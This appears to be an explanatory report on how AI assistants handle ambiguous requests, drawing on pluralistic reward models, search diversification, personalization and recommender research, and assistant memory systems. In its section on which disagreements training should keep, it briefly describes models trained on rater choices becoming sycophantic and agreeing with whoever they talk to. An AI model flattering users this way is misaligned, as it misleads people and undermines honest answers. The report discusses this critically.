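*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits a small set of reward models without using group labels. Each model gets a weight, so that the combined weight of the models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60–40 between "15 April" and "31 January", the models that favor "15 April" would have a combined weight of 0.6, and those that favor "31 January" would have 0.4. The method needs votes from several raters on every comparison, but no information about who they are.

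They tested it on four datasets averaging 3.5 to 10 judgments per comparison, though in one dataset the judgments came from models instead of people. Sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always predicts a single winner, and the improvement leveled off at about six. This comparison is limited because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. The advantage of the set is that each reward model represents a consistent point of view, which developers can use to train a separate language model.

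How much the majority loses depends on how the company uses the resulting language models. It could combine their answers into a list, choose the one that best matches a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to its weight. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism and share their advantages and drawbacks. The company would also have to train and run several models instead of one.

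Leaving out the raters' identities also hides whether the same people disagree with the majority every time, as a persistent minority would. Halpern and colleagues explain in a 2025 paper that many different populations could produce exactly the same vote splits. A company that wants to know whether its default keeps failing the same users has to link at least some judgments made by the same rater, even if it removes the raters' names.

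### Choosing whom to ask

Human judgments are expensive, so developers increasingly have AI models predict what people would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of human judgments to correct the predictions. The method estimates how much each question would improve the data about a particular person, then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly and to any group the developers want to prioritize. It needs a profile of each person and predictions from several models before it chooses whom to ask.

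With human labels for 20 percent of comparisons, the method achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement expected from a full set of correct labels. The best competing method achieved 50 to 59 percent. These training experiments used synthetic personas, and the "human" labels came from existing datasets, so the gains may differ with real raters.

Ding and colleagues also measured how prioritizing one group affects everyone else. They randomly chose a tenth of the personas as the priority group. When they doubled the group's weight and also favored poorly predicted personas, the data about the group improved by about 4 points out of 100, while the average across all personas fell by 0.1 to 0.2. Doubling the weight alone raised the group's score by 9 to 10 points, but it used more than a third of the budget on that group, and the worst-predicted personas did worse.

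These differences had mostly disappeared by the end of training. Across four priority settings, the finished models' scores varied by no more than 0.13 points in the two datasets where the researchers checked. Choosing the most informative questions instead of random ones made a larger difference, at least 0.37 points. So priorities that look important in the data may have little effect on how well the finished model serves people.

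A company could use this approach for vague requests by asking a sample of users what they meant. If its model often misreads Spanish speakers in Honduras but already understands those in Mexico, the company might ask more users in Honduras and fewer in Mexico, who would lose little from the change.

### Which disagreements should training keep?

Some disagreements among raters may not be worth preserving. If 40 percent of raters prefer an answer because they believe something false, a model that preserved their view would mislead people, and a model that averaged it with the truth would still mislead them sometimes, though less often. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers shouldn't aim at people's combined preferences at all. They want AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where raters would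 reward something else. For example, raters often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, so training on their choices encourages sycophancy. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), which is more supportive of pluralism, also accepts that "not every expressed preference should be surfaced, weighted, or enacted."

This is a good objection to treating all disagreement alike, but a weak one to preserving different readings. Kazeev and Phan themselves include "missing-context defaults" among the things that should vary between people. A rater in Ohio who prefers "15 April" and one in Leeds who prefers "31 January" can both be right, because they read the question differently. But the model should not learn to give a false answer such as "You don't have to declare cash income", however many raters prefer it.

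Both kinds of disagreement look the same in the data. A 60–40 split might mean that raters read the request differently or that 40 percent of them are mistaken. Removing unusual views doesn't solve this, because a rare view isn't necessarily wrong. Halpern and colleagues' 2025 method can discard reward models that disagree too often with raters as a whole. This may remove some objectionable opinions, but it could also remove the reading of someone from a small country who wants her own country's deadline.

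In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that even an assistant that reflects many views overall can agree with whoever it is talking to, so an individual user may not see the disagreement. They want the assistant to make disagreement visible and change its position only for good reasons. For example, it should change its answer if a user says "I meant the UK", but not just because she is irritated at being told she owes a penalty.

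Developers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking raters to write down what they took the request to mean before they compare answers. They could then check the answers' accuracy under each reading and separately count how many raters chose each one. Each comparison would take a little longer, and some cases would remain hard, such as a disagreement about whether a summary of the inheritance tax debate is balanced.

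## What have search engines and recommender systems learned about the same choice?

Search engines had to handle vague requests long before AI assistants did. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and often the search engine has only that word to work with. Recommender systems, which choose videos, songs or products to show people, have even less to work with, because a person who opens YouTube hasn't said what she wants. Researchers in both fields have compared showing everyone the same list with tailoring the list to each person, sometimes using click records from more than a million people.

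### How one meaning fills the page

Search engines have traditionally estimated how likely each page is to be relevant to the person searching, then listed the pages from most to least likely. Stephen Robertson set out this rule, the probability ranking principle, in 1977. His paper included a counterexample by W. S. Cooper, as Li and Zhang (2018) explain in *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents*.

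Suppose 100 people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 50 want the animal. Any of nine car pages would satisfy the first group, but only one page would satisfy the second. Each car page has a two-thirds chance of being relevant and the animal page has a one-third chance, so ranking by relevance puts the animal page tenth. Moving it up to second wouldn't affect the people who want the car, because the first result already satisfies them. The average position of the first useful result would improve from 4 to 1.3.

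The rule fails because it scores each page separately. The second car page is as likely to be relevant as the first, but it adds nothing for someone who has already found what she wanted.

### Assuming that the earlier results failed

Search diversification means choosing results that cover several readings of a query. *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) proposed choosing each result as if the user had rejected all the ones above it. If someone searches for "jaguar" and a good page about cars doesn't help, she probably wanted something else, so the next result is more likely to be about the animal.

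In their worked example, 70 percent of users mean reading A and 30 percent mean reading B. The best page for A would satisfy half of the people who mean A, and the next best would satisfy 20 percent. Three pages for B would each satisfy 33 percent of the people who mean B. The best A page ranks first because it would satisfy 35 percent of all users (0.7 × 0.5). Another 35 percent of all users mean A but would still be looking, so the second A page would satisfy only 7 percent of all users (0.35 × 0.2). A page for B would satisfy about 10 percent (0.3 × 0.33), so it ranks second. The full list of five has two pages for A and three for B, even though most people mean A.

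Dividing the page in proportion to what people mean would produce a different page. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of "Flash", which could mean Adobe's software, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in England. If 60 percent of people wanted the software, six of the ten results would be about it, but a link to Adobe's official site might be all those people need.

On about 900 queries, the method scored higher than three commercial search engines. This test favored it, because the researchers used the same estimates of what people meant to build the lists and to score them. In a smaller test, crowdworkers chose what each of 200 queries meant and rated the results. The method's top five results scored 0.869, compared with 0.860 for a commercial search engine. The crowdworkers disagreed about the meaning of more than 70 percent of the queries, though the researchers had picked queries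 with at least three possible topics.

### Protecting the worst-served users

Agrawal and colleagues aimed to satisfy the "average user". *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) shows that an average can look good even when a large minority of users gets nothing. Its example uses NDCG-IA, a standard measure of diversity that Agrawal and colleagues introduced alongside their method.

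Suppose 51 percent of people want the car, 49 percent want the animal, and there is room for two results. The measure scores the page from 0 to 1 for each group, then averages the scores according to the size of the groups. The second result counts for 63 percent as much as the first. A page with two car results scores 1 for the car group and 0 for the animal group, which averages to 0.51. A page with a car result followed by an animal result scores 0.61 and 0.39, which averages to 0.50. The measure therefore gives the higher score to the page that has nothing for 49 percent of users. (Takehi and colleagues print 0.60 instead of 0.51 for the page with two car results, apparently by mistake, but the order is the same.) The selection method that Agrawal and colleagues proposed would choose the mixed page, so their measure can give a lower score to the kind of page their method was designed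 to produce.

Simpler measures don't help. If a results page is scored by adding up the average relevance of each result, every car page contributes 0.51 and every animal page 0.49, whatever else is on the page. Ten car pages score 5.1, while five of each score 5.0. Takehi and colleagues prove that for any linear measure, which adds up results in this way, averaging over readings gives the same score as ignoring the readings and ranking by overall relevance. Under such a measure, weighting each reading by its share of users therefore does nothing to protect minorities.

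Their alternative, VRisk, considers only the worst-served fraction of users, β. For each reading r, the loss ℓ(r) is the gap between how well the page serves that reading and how well the best possible page would serve it. VRisk is then

the minimum over z of [ z + (1/β) × Σ p(r) × max(0, ℓ(r) − z) ],

where p(r) is the share of users who mean r and z is a cutoff. The best cutoff is the loss at the edge of the worst-served fraction, so the formula gives the average loss within that fraction. Takehi and colleagues borrowed the idea from finance, where the same formula measures how much an investment loses on average in its worst outcomes.

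If both results on the two-result page are about cars, the loss based on average relevance is 0 for car fans and 1 for animal fans. With one result of each kind, the loss is 0.5 for everyone.

| Users counted | Two car pages | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (β = 1) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Worst-served half (β = 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Worst-served tenth (β = 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A lower score is better, so the one-sided page does better only when the score includes nearly all users. As β approaches zero, the score depends entirely on the worst-served reading, even if only one user in a million means it. Training a language model for its worst-off group has the same weakness. An intermediate β lets a designer protect sizable minorities without reorganizing every page around a very rare request.

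Takehi and colleagues built pages by repeatedly adding the result that lowered VRisk the most. They tested this on two collections of search queries and on film ratings from 42,902 people, treating each film genre as a reading. With β at 5 percent, the loss for the worst-served readings was 20 to 30 percent lower than with ordinary ranking, while average relevance was 3 to 5 percent lower. The best outcome was a 33 percent reduction in loss with a 2 percent fall in average relevance, on lists of 25 results from one of the search collections. The paper describes this as 33 percent fewer worst-case failures, but VRisk measures how badly a page serves people, not how many of them find nothing.

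On the same measure, most existing diversification methods did little or no better than ordinary ranking, partly because their designers had other goals. A company could also set a minimum relevance for every reading. When the researchers set it at only 20 percent of the maximum possible for each reading, their method met the target on all three datasets with almost no loss of average relevance.

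These tests used existing relevance ratings, so they don't show whether people would be happier with the pages. The method also needs an estimate of how many people mean each reading. One of the search collections had no such figures, so the researchers treated all readings as equally common. VRisk rose when they added random errors to the estimates, but it remained lower than with the other methods.

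### Which searches gain from personalization?

Diversification still gives everyone the same page. Personalization could put the animal first for a zoologist and the car first for a mechanic, but not every query needs it. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, used people's relevance ratings and search logs to find out which queries do. People who type the same words want the same results for some queries and very different results for others.

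They measured these differences in two ways. Click entropy measures how widely people's clicks are spread over the results. It is the sum of −s × log₂(s) over all the results, where s is the share of clicks each result receives. It is 0 if everyone clicks the same result, 1 if clicks split evenly between two results, and 2 if they split evenly among four. The other measure, potential for personalization, compares the best single list for a group with the best list for each member.

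Click entropy is easy to calculate but can be misleading, because someone researching a holiday may click six results that all fit the same meaning. Teevan and colleagues note that the quality of the results and the type of task also affect how much clicks vary. They trained models to predict which queries would benefit from personalization. *To personalize or not to personalize* (2008), a blog post about the paper, reports that the most useful clues in the query itself were its length, the number of suggested searches and whether it contained part of a web address. A search engine can therefore make a rough guess about whether to personalize a query's results even if few people have clicked on them.

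Dou, Song and Wen (2007), in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies*, tested five kinds of personalization on 12 days of logs from Microsoft's MSN search engine. Personalization helped considerably when click entropy was high, meaning that people who entered the same query clicked on different results, and made little difference when it was low. It could help with "mouse", which means different things to a biologist and a programmer, but nearly everyone who searches for "Google" wants Google's home page. It could also make results worse, because a sports fan who searches for "office" may want help with Microsoft's software, not sports pages. A follow-up study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Web Search*, proposed using click entropy to decide whether to personalize a query.

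An assistant could make the same distinction. Knowing that a user lives in Leeds helps it answer "When is my tax return due?" but not "What is the boiling point of water?", and using the location where it doesn't matter only adds a risk of mistakes.

### How much personalization helped

Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked 125 Microsoft employees to judge which search results they personally would want. One person who searched for "cancer" wanted information about treatments, while another wanted the astrological sign. Even people who described the same goal disagreed about which results were relevant. Three participants who said they wanted information about Microsoft the company rated 26 of the 40 results as relevant between them, but only six of those were relevant to more than one of them. So understanding what someone means by a request doesn't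 guarantee an answer that satisfies them.

The researchers then reordered results using the documents on each person's computer and the websites they had visited. They scored the lists from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible order for that person. The ordinary web ranking, which is the same for everyone, scored 0.57. Personalizing with documents alone scored 0.47, and using only past visits scored 0.53. Combining all three raised the score to 0.59. The ordinary ranking used much richer information about what people generally find useful, and personalization worked best as an adjustment to it.

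A five-week trial with 170 employees suggests that the benefit of personalization also depends on how much data the system has about the person. People clicked in a special area above the search results 4.3 percent of the time when it showed ordinary web results and 5.5 percent of the time when it showed personalized ones. The rate for personalized results was only 4.2 percent, no better than without personalization, when one to five items in the person's files and history matched the query, but 7.5 percent when more than 100 did. The extra data may not explain the whole difference, because the participants all worked for one company and someone with many files on a topic may also search for it differently.

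### Popular items and unusual tastes

Recommender systems often favor popular items, even for people with unusual tastes, a tendency called popularity bias. Popular films, for example, have more ratings, so people's reactions to them are easier to predict. The usual way of testing a system also rewards it for recommending hits. Researchers hide some of the films each person has watched and check whether the system recommends them. Most of the hidden films are popular, so a system that recommends the same hits to everyone can score well.

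Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, grouped film viewers by how much they liked popular films. Several common algorithms recommended far more popular films to people with niche tastes than their viewing histories justified. Viewers who mostly watched blockbusters got lists much closer to what they usually watched. The disadvantage for people with niche tastes is persistent because they are in the minority nearly every time they open the app, whereas the misreading of a tax question is a one-off.

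Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2020) repeated the study with 3,000 listeners on the music service Last.fm and found that people with the least mainstream tastes got the least accurate recommendations. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) reran three studies, on films, music and books, that had reached different results. They concluded that much of the disagreement came from how the researchers had evaluated the algorithms, though the data, the choice of algorithms and the way the studies grouped users also mattered. Niche users therefore face a real risk of poor service, but its size depends heavily on the system and on how researchers measure it.

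*All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) looked at age and gender instead of taste. Film and music recommendations were more accurate for some groups than others, but the largest group didn't always get the best ones. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022) repeated and extended the analysis and found that accuracy was lower for women than for men and declined steadily with age among older users. It was higher for people from countries with more users in the data. Being in a small group can therefore be a disadvantage, but it doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, so a company that checks only its smallest groups may miss others that are served poorly.

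### Matching a person's mix of interests

A recommender system can neglect one person's minor interests, just as it can neglect the interests of a minority of users. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), Harald Steck of Netflix imagines someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A system optimized only for accuracy may recommend nothing but romances, because a romance is the best guess for every place on the list. Steck argues that the list should be calibrated to the viewer's interests, with about 30 percent action films.

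Steck's method scores the mismatch between her history and the list with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that limits how far a language model moves during preference training. If p(g) is the share of genre g in her history and q(g) is its share of the list, the mismatch is the sum of p(g) × ln(p(g)/q(g)). The method mixes a little of p into q, so that leaving out a genre doesn't make the mismatch infinite. It then chooses the list that maximizes

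(1 − λ) × predicted relevance − λ × mismatch,

where λ sets the importance of calibration. If the mixture contains 1 percent of p, a ten-film list with three action films has a mismatch of 0. The mismatch is about 0.03 with two action films, 0.15 with one and 1.13 with none. The penalty is small for getting the proportions slightly wrong and large for dropping an interest completely.

Proportional lists make more sense for films than for "Flash", because the viewer likes both genres and will probably want an action film some evening soon, whereas someone looking for Adobe's software has no use for the village. In tests by Takehi and colleagues, calibration protected the worst-served readings no better than ordinary ranking did. This doesn't make calibration a failure by Steck's standard, which is to match proportions, not to limit the worst loss.

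An assistant should treat a 70–30 split among users differently from a 70–30 split within one user's habits. If a user writes 70 percent of her emails in English and 30 percent in French, the assistant should choose the language of her next email by looking at who will receive it. It shouldn't write 30 percent of that email in French, or choose French at random three times in ten. It can learn from the proportions to be ready for both languages, but not which one she wants this time.

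*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) tested diversifying the recommendations each user sees on YouTube. The system estimated whether each person wanted videos from familiar channels or new ones, then applied Agrawal and colleagues' method to those estimates. The number of daily users rose by 0.05 percent and YouTube's own measure of enjoyment by 0.09 percent. Both changes were small but statistically significant, on a service with billions of users. More diversification always made the recommendations less relevant on average, and the number of daily users was highest at a moderate level. Each person's interest in new channels had a fairly stable daily average but varied over the day, so a profile that is accurate in general can still be wrong about what someone wants at a particular time.

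### New users and feedback loops

Recommender systems have no history to draw on when a person has just opened an account. They usually show new users popular items, which is a population default, or ask them to pick a few favorites. Teevan and colleagues suggest using evidence about the individual where there is enough, and otherwise falling back gradually to evidence about similar people and then to what people in general want. A new user with unusual tastes gets the least suitable recommendations at the start and may leave before the system has learned anything about her.

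When she leaves, she also changes the data. Suppose 51 of 100 people searching for "jaguar" want the car, 49 want the animal, and the page shows only cars. All 51 car fans click a result. Nine of the others click one out of curiosity, and 40 leave. The log contains 60 clicks, all on car pages, so the animal seems to interest nobody. If most of the clicks are on the top result, click entropy will be low too, and a search engine that uses it to decide when to personalize won't personalize these results. Click entropy is therefore least reliable for this decision when the default results are already the most one-sided.

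This is a feedback loop, in which a system's choices shape the data that its developers later use to train or check it. Search clicks show part of the mechanism. Teevan and colleagues compared clicks in the search logs of about 1.5 million people with the Microsoft employees' relevance ratings. The first two results got more clicks, and the ninth and tenth fewer, than the ratings would predict. Clicks also varied less from person to person than the ratings did, probably because the order of the results influenced what people clicked. Wang and colleagues' YouTube system has a related weakness. It infers that someone wanted a new channel from her watching one, and she is less likely to watch one if the page shows her few.

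Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated the feedback loop that arises when developers train recommender systems on data from people who have already been following recommendations. People's choices became more alike, but this didn't make people better off. In another simulation, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) found that the loop generally had a stronger effect on users in the minority group. Both results depend on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations, so they show how the loop can work but not how strong it is on any real service.

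A search engine can weaken the loop by giving one of its ten places to a page about the animal and seeing who clicks. This is harder for an assistant that gives one answer. To learn how many people mean the British deadline, it would have to tell some Americans "31 January" or ask a sample of users what they meant.

### From a page of results to a single answer

Search engines can easily diversify their results because a page has room for several interpretations of a query, and people can skip the ones they don't want. If there were room for only one result, Cooper's counterexample would no longer hold, and showing the car page would satisfy as many of the 150 people as possible.

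Agrawal and colleagues describe a case where the best page to show depends on how many results the search engine can display. Half the users mean one reading of a query and half mean the other. One general page would satisfy 80 percent of either group, while two specialized pages would each satisfy everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If the engine can show two results, the specialized pages are best because together they satisfy everyone. If it can show only one, the general page is better because it satisfies 80 percent of users instead of 50. An assistant that can give only one answer might therefore look for one that works under several readings, such as a bread recipe with quantities in both grams and cups.

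No single date answers the tax question for everyone. If a misreading has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1, VRisk for the worst-served tenth of users is 10 for both "15 April" and "31 January", even though "31 January" is wrong for more than twice as many people. VRisk can't separate two answers that are each wrong for at least a tenth of users, but it is lower for asking, at 1.

Mistakes are also easier to see on a results page. Someone who wanted the animal knows at once that a page full of cars is wrong, but a British user who reads "15 April" in an assistant's answer has no such warning. The same distribution of intents can therefore justify defaulting to what most users mean in a search engine but not in an assistant.

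An assistant has even less room to cover several meanings when it acts. If told to book a flight to Rochester, it has to choose between the cities in New York and Minnesota, and a ticket to one is no use to someone who meant the other. It could show flights to both before buying, but then the user would be back to choosing from a page of results.

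## How can an assistant work out what one particular user means?

When an assistant can give only one answer, it needs evidence about the person asking. That evidence ranges from what she typed for this request to traits a model guesses from how she writes.

### Where the evidence comes from

Users reveal what they mean most openly in the request itself, and next most openly earlier in the same conversation. Someone who asks "When is my Self Assessment return due?" has used the British name for the system, so the assistant hardly needs another clue that she means the UK deadline. A user who mentioned HMRC three messages earlier did so while asking a different question, possibly about her sister's taxes.

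Custom instructions are notes that a user writes once and the assistant receives in every chat. "I'm a freelancer in Leeds" settles the tax question, as long as the user updates it when she moves. Account settings may include a region that the user chose from a menu, but an app can also estimate her location from an internet address without her doing anything. Either way, the request may depend on something other than where she is, as with the American in Paris.

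Stored memories are notes that the assistant's software keeps from earlier chats, often without being asked. Inferred traits are the least transparent source, such as a nationality guessed from spelling or a profession guessed from the topics someone asks about. The user never stated these traits and may not know that the assistant has guessed them.

Evidence that a user gives openly can be weaker than evidence gathered in the background. An IP address, for example, is usually a better guide to someone's country than a passing remark about the weather. But users can more easily correct mistakes in information they gave openly, because they can reread their custom instructions but can't easily see a guess about their nationality.

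### How far should one cue move the answer?

Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change the probability of each reading:

p(r | cue) = p(cue | r) × p(r) / p(cue).

The assistant starts with p(r), which comes from the intent distribution. It then adjusts p(r) for the cue using p(cue | r), the share of people meaning r who show the cue, and p(cue), the share of all senders who show it.

This example returns to the tax question with three cues and invented frequencies. In it, 6 percent of British senders sign off with "cheers", compared with 2 percent of Americans and 4 percent of everyone else. Sixty percent of British and Australian senders use British spelling, compared with 4 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Canadians and others. Ten percent of British senders have mentioned HMRC, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone else.

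| Reading | No cue | "Cheers" | British spelling | Mention of HMRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 29% | 38% | 95% |
| Canada | 10% | 13% | 17% | under 1% |
| Australia | 10% | 13% | 26% | under 1% |
| Elsewhere | 5% | 6% | 9% | under 1% |

When a message includes "cheers", the American deadline is still the most likely reading. The word is three times as common among British senders as among Americans, but there are four times as many American senders. British spelling is 15 times as common among British senders as among Americans, which makes the British deadline the most likely reading, although 62 percent of the people who use British spelling mean something else.

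If a misreading is 10 times as bad as a question, the assistant should answer without asking only when it is more than 90 percent sure of its reading. Only the mention of HMRC makes it that sure. A cue has to be more than 51 times as common among British senders as among everyone else to have that effect. If the users are just curious and a misreading is only 1.5 times as bad as a question, the threshold drops to 33 percent. The assistant should then give the American date after "cheers" and the British date after British spelling. A weak cue does not override the population default, although it can make the assistant less sure of that default.

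Two cues are stronger evidence than one, but the second adds less when both have the same cause. "Cheers" and British spelling often do, and a man who grew up in Leeds but now files his taxes in Ohio may well use both. The assistant could multiply their effects only if the two cues were independent among people from the same country, in which case the British deadline would become about 11 times as likely as the American one.

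When the assistant infers a trait from a cue, the new percentages show how often each meaning occurs among people who send this request and show this cue. Acting on them gives the user the most common reading in that smaller group. If she tells the assistant directly, for example by writing "I file in the UK", it no longer has to rely on what similar people mean.

### How assistant memory works

Chat assistants don't usually carry out this calculation. Their software gives the model the evidence as text, and the model's training determines how much weight each item gets. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that telling an assistant something almost never changes the model itself. Even within one conversation, the software typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one.

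Memory across conversations takes four steps. First, the system extracts something worth keeping, such as "User is allergic to gluten." It then stores this either as a separate entry, in a summary of the chat, or in a profile of the user. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant. Finally, it adds them to the model's context, the text the model receives before it replies. A user who asks for dinner ideas can then get gluten-free ones without mentioning her allergy again.

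A system can give the model a short profile in full, but usually not a long history. Many systems therefore search the history with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts on similar subjects have similar numbers, and the software picks the stored notes whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

Each step can go wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who is looking for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the system concludes that the user can eat gluten, the error will affect later recommendations. They add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a system's conclusions about a user may be as regulated as the information she gave it.

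### What ChatGPT stored about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved to memory during real use. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained copies of their chats under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The records of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT created each entry by sending a short text to an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers could trace the entry to the message that prompted it.

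Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96 percent without being asked. The true share created without being asked might be slightly lower, because the researchers searched for particular words and could have missed requests phrased differently, such as "keep this in mind". They could also have missed requests in other languages, since the examples they list are all in English and most of the users lived in Europe.

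About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. About 7 percent contained data with special legal protection, mainly health data, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. These shares are rough because GPT-4o labeled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74 percent of the time. More than half of the entries described a state of mind, usually something the user wanted.

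On average, 84 percent of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's conversation or in earlier memories. Dash and colleagues describe this as 84 percent of the memories being grounded in what users had said. The overlap was 47 percent with the latest message alone and 63 percent with all the user's messages in the conversation, so some of the remaining overlap may come from ChatGPT repeating its own notes.

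A separate check is more informative about accuracy. GPT-4o judged that 77 percent of the entries stated or paraphrased something in the user's history, and that another 14 percent followed logically from it. It rated 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported, though some of those came from uploaded files that it couldn't see. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for similar bands. The person probably does like Nirvana, but could have been making a playlist for a friend.

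This is fairly encouraging for vague requests. Most entries reflect something the user said, so a note that she lives in Leeds is probably right, or at least was when ChatGPT saved it. But users rarely ask for these notes, so she may not know that this one exists or think to correct it.

### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

The study covers entries that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, as the feature did when it launched in April 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past chats that it had not saved as memories. Users could switch off either kind of memory or open a Temporary Chat that used neither, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that paying subscribers have been able to see which past chats contributed to an answer since January 2026.

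In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing this arrangement with "dreaming", a background process that reviews many conversations and combines them into one picture of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the older saved memories tended to go stale. In its example, a user who once said she was in Singapore later asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore even though she has left. The new system is meant to update a memory such as "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

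The update also added a page that summarizes what ChatGPT has stored about the user, sorted into categories such as work and travel. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, users can choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again" for individual entries. The page makes stored information more transparent than it was for the 80 users in the study, if people visit it.

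In OpenAI's own tests, its 2026 system scored higher than its 2025 system. Recall of facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 percent, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The new system still failed about a quarter of the tests that depended on the passage of time.

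### Learning preferences from comparisons

Memory stores what a user wants in words. Developers can also represent it in numbers by giving each user a reward model of her own. Training a separate model for everyone would take far too many comparisons, so the usual approach shares most of the model and personalizes a small part of it. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, writes user i's reward for answer a to request x as

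R_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a).

The features φ(x, a) describe the answer and are the same for everyone. The user vector λ_i holds this user's weight for each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. As in pooled training, the Bradley–Terry formula uses the gap between two answers' rewards to predict which one the user will choose.

Suppose the features are brevity and coverage. "15 April" scores 1 for brevity and 0 for coverage, while a list of deadlines scores 0.2 and 1. A user with weights of 2 and 1 gives the date a reward of 2 and the list 1.4, so the model predicts that she will choose the date about 65 percent of the time. A user with weights of 1 and 2 gives the date 1 and the list 2.2, so the model predicts that he will choose the list about 77 percent of the time. A pooled model would make the same prediction for both users.

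An assistant can estimate a new user's weights from a few of her choices. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, collect comparisons from many people without recording who made them. For each comparison, they subtract the features of the rejected option from those of the preferred one. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main directions in which these differences vary. One direction might run from cautious to fast, for example.

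The new user then compares a few pairs, and the method weights each direction by how well it predicts her choices. Suppose there are only two candidates, one direction that gives each of her choices a probability of 80 percent and its reverse, which gives each 20 percent. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. Because the method averages the evidence over her choices, ten such choices produce the same weights as two. Bayes' rule would multiply the evidence instead, and the first direction's weight would soon be close to 1. Averaging makes the method slower to settle on one kind of user, which is safer when choices are noisy.

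Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving and robot control, not on chatbots, although it builds on earlier work with language models. They trained a new policy for each user, which would be expensive for an assistant with millions of users. In a cheaper method, one shared model writes several answers to each request, and the software returns the one that scores highest under the user's own reward.

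An assistant could learn from comparisons that a user prefers a list of possibilities to a single guess, which she might never think to say. But comparisons are a poor way to find out where she files her taxes, because she would have to look at wrong tax dates to reveal something she could state in two words.

### When other users' choices help

Kang notes that personalized reward models beat pooled ones in some studies, while in others pooled models often did as well or better. Kang also proves when learning personalized reward models can be efficient, which depends on how much users differ from one another.

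The model has to learn the shared features from everyone's comparisons. If everyone who likes short answers likes informal ones to the same degree, their choices can't show which of the two features matters, and the model might misjudge a short but formal answer. Kang's condition is that users' vectors must together cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best for someone, though they don't need to cover other directions.

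Kang measures success by regret, the difference in reward between the best answer for a user and the answer she got, added up over time. If the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current estimates keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret keeps growing under every method in the class Kang studies, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The condition also helps when a method learns from a fixed set of past comparisons, because halving the permitted error then takes only about the same number of extra comparisons each time.

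Disagreement among raters, which pooled training treats as noise, can make personalization possible. A company that recruits raters with similar tastes may learn too little to serve anyone else, even if it later gives each user her own vector. The proof assumes a fixed set of users and a clear gap between the best answer and the next best. Assuming a clear gap is reasonable for a question about a tax deadline, where a wrong date is plainly worse, but less so for a request to write a Valentine's card.

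### Finding the evidence that matters

Even if the evidence exists, an assistant has to find it and see why it matters. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on something about the user. For instance, "Remind me of the formula for entropy" has one answer for a physicist and another for someone who works on information theory. Each request comes with a long chat history in which the user reveals the relevant trait only indirectly, in conversations about other topics.

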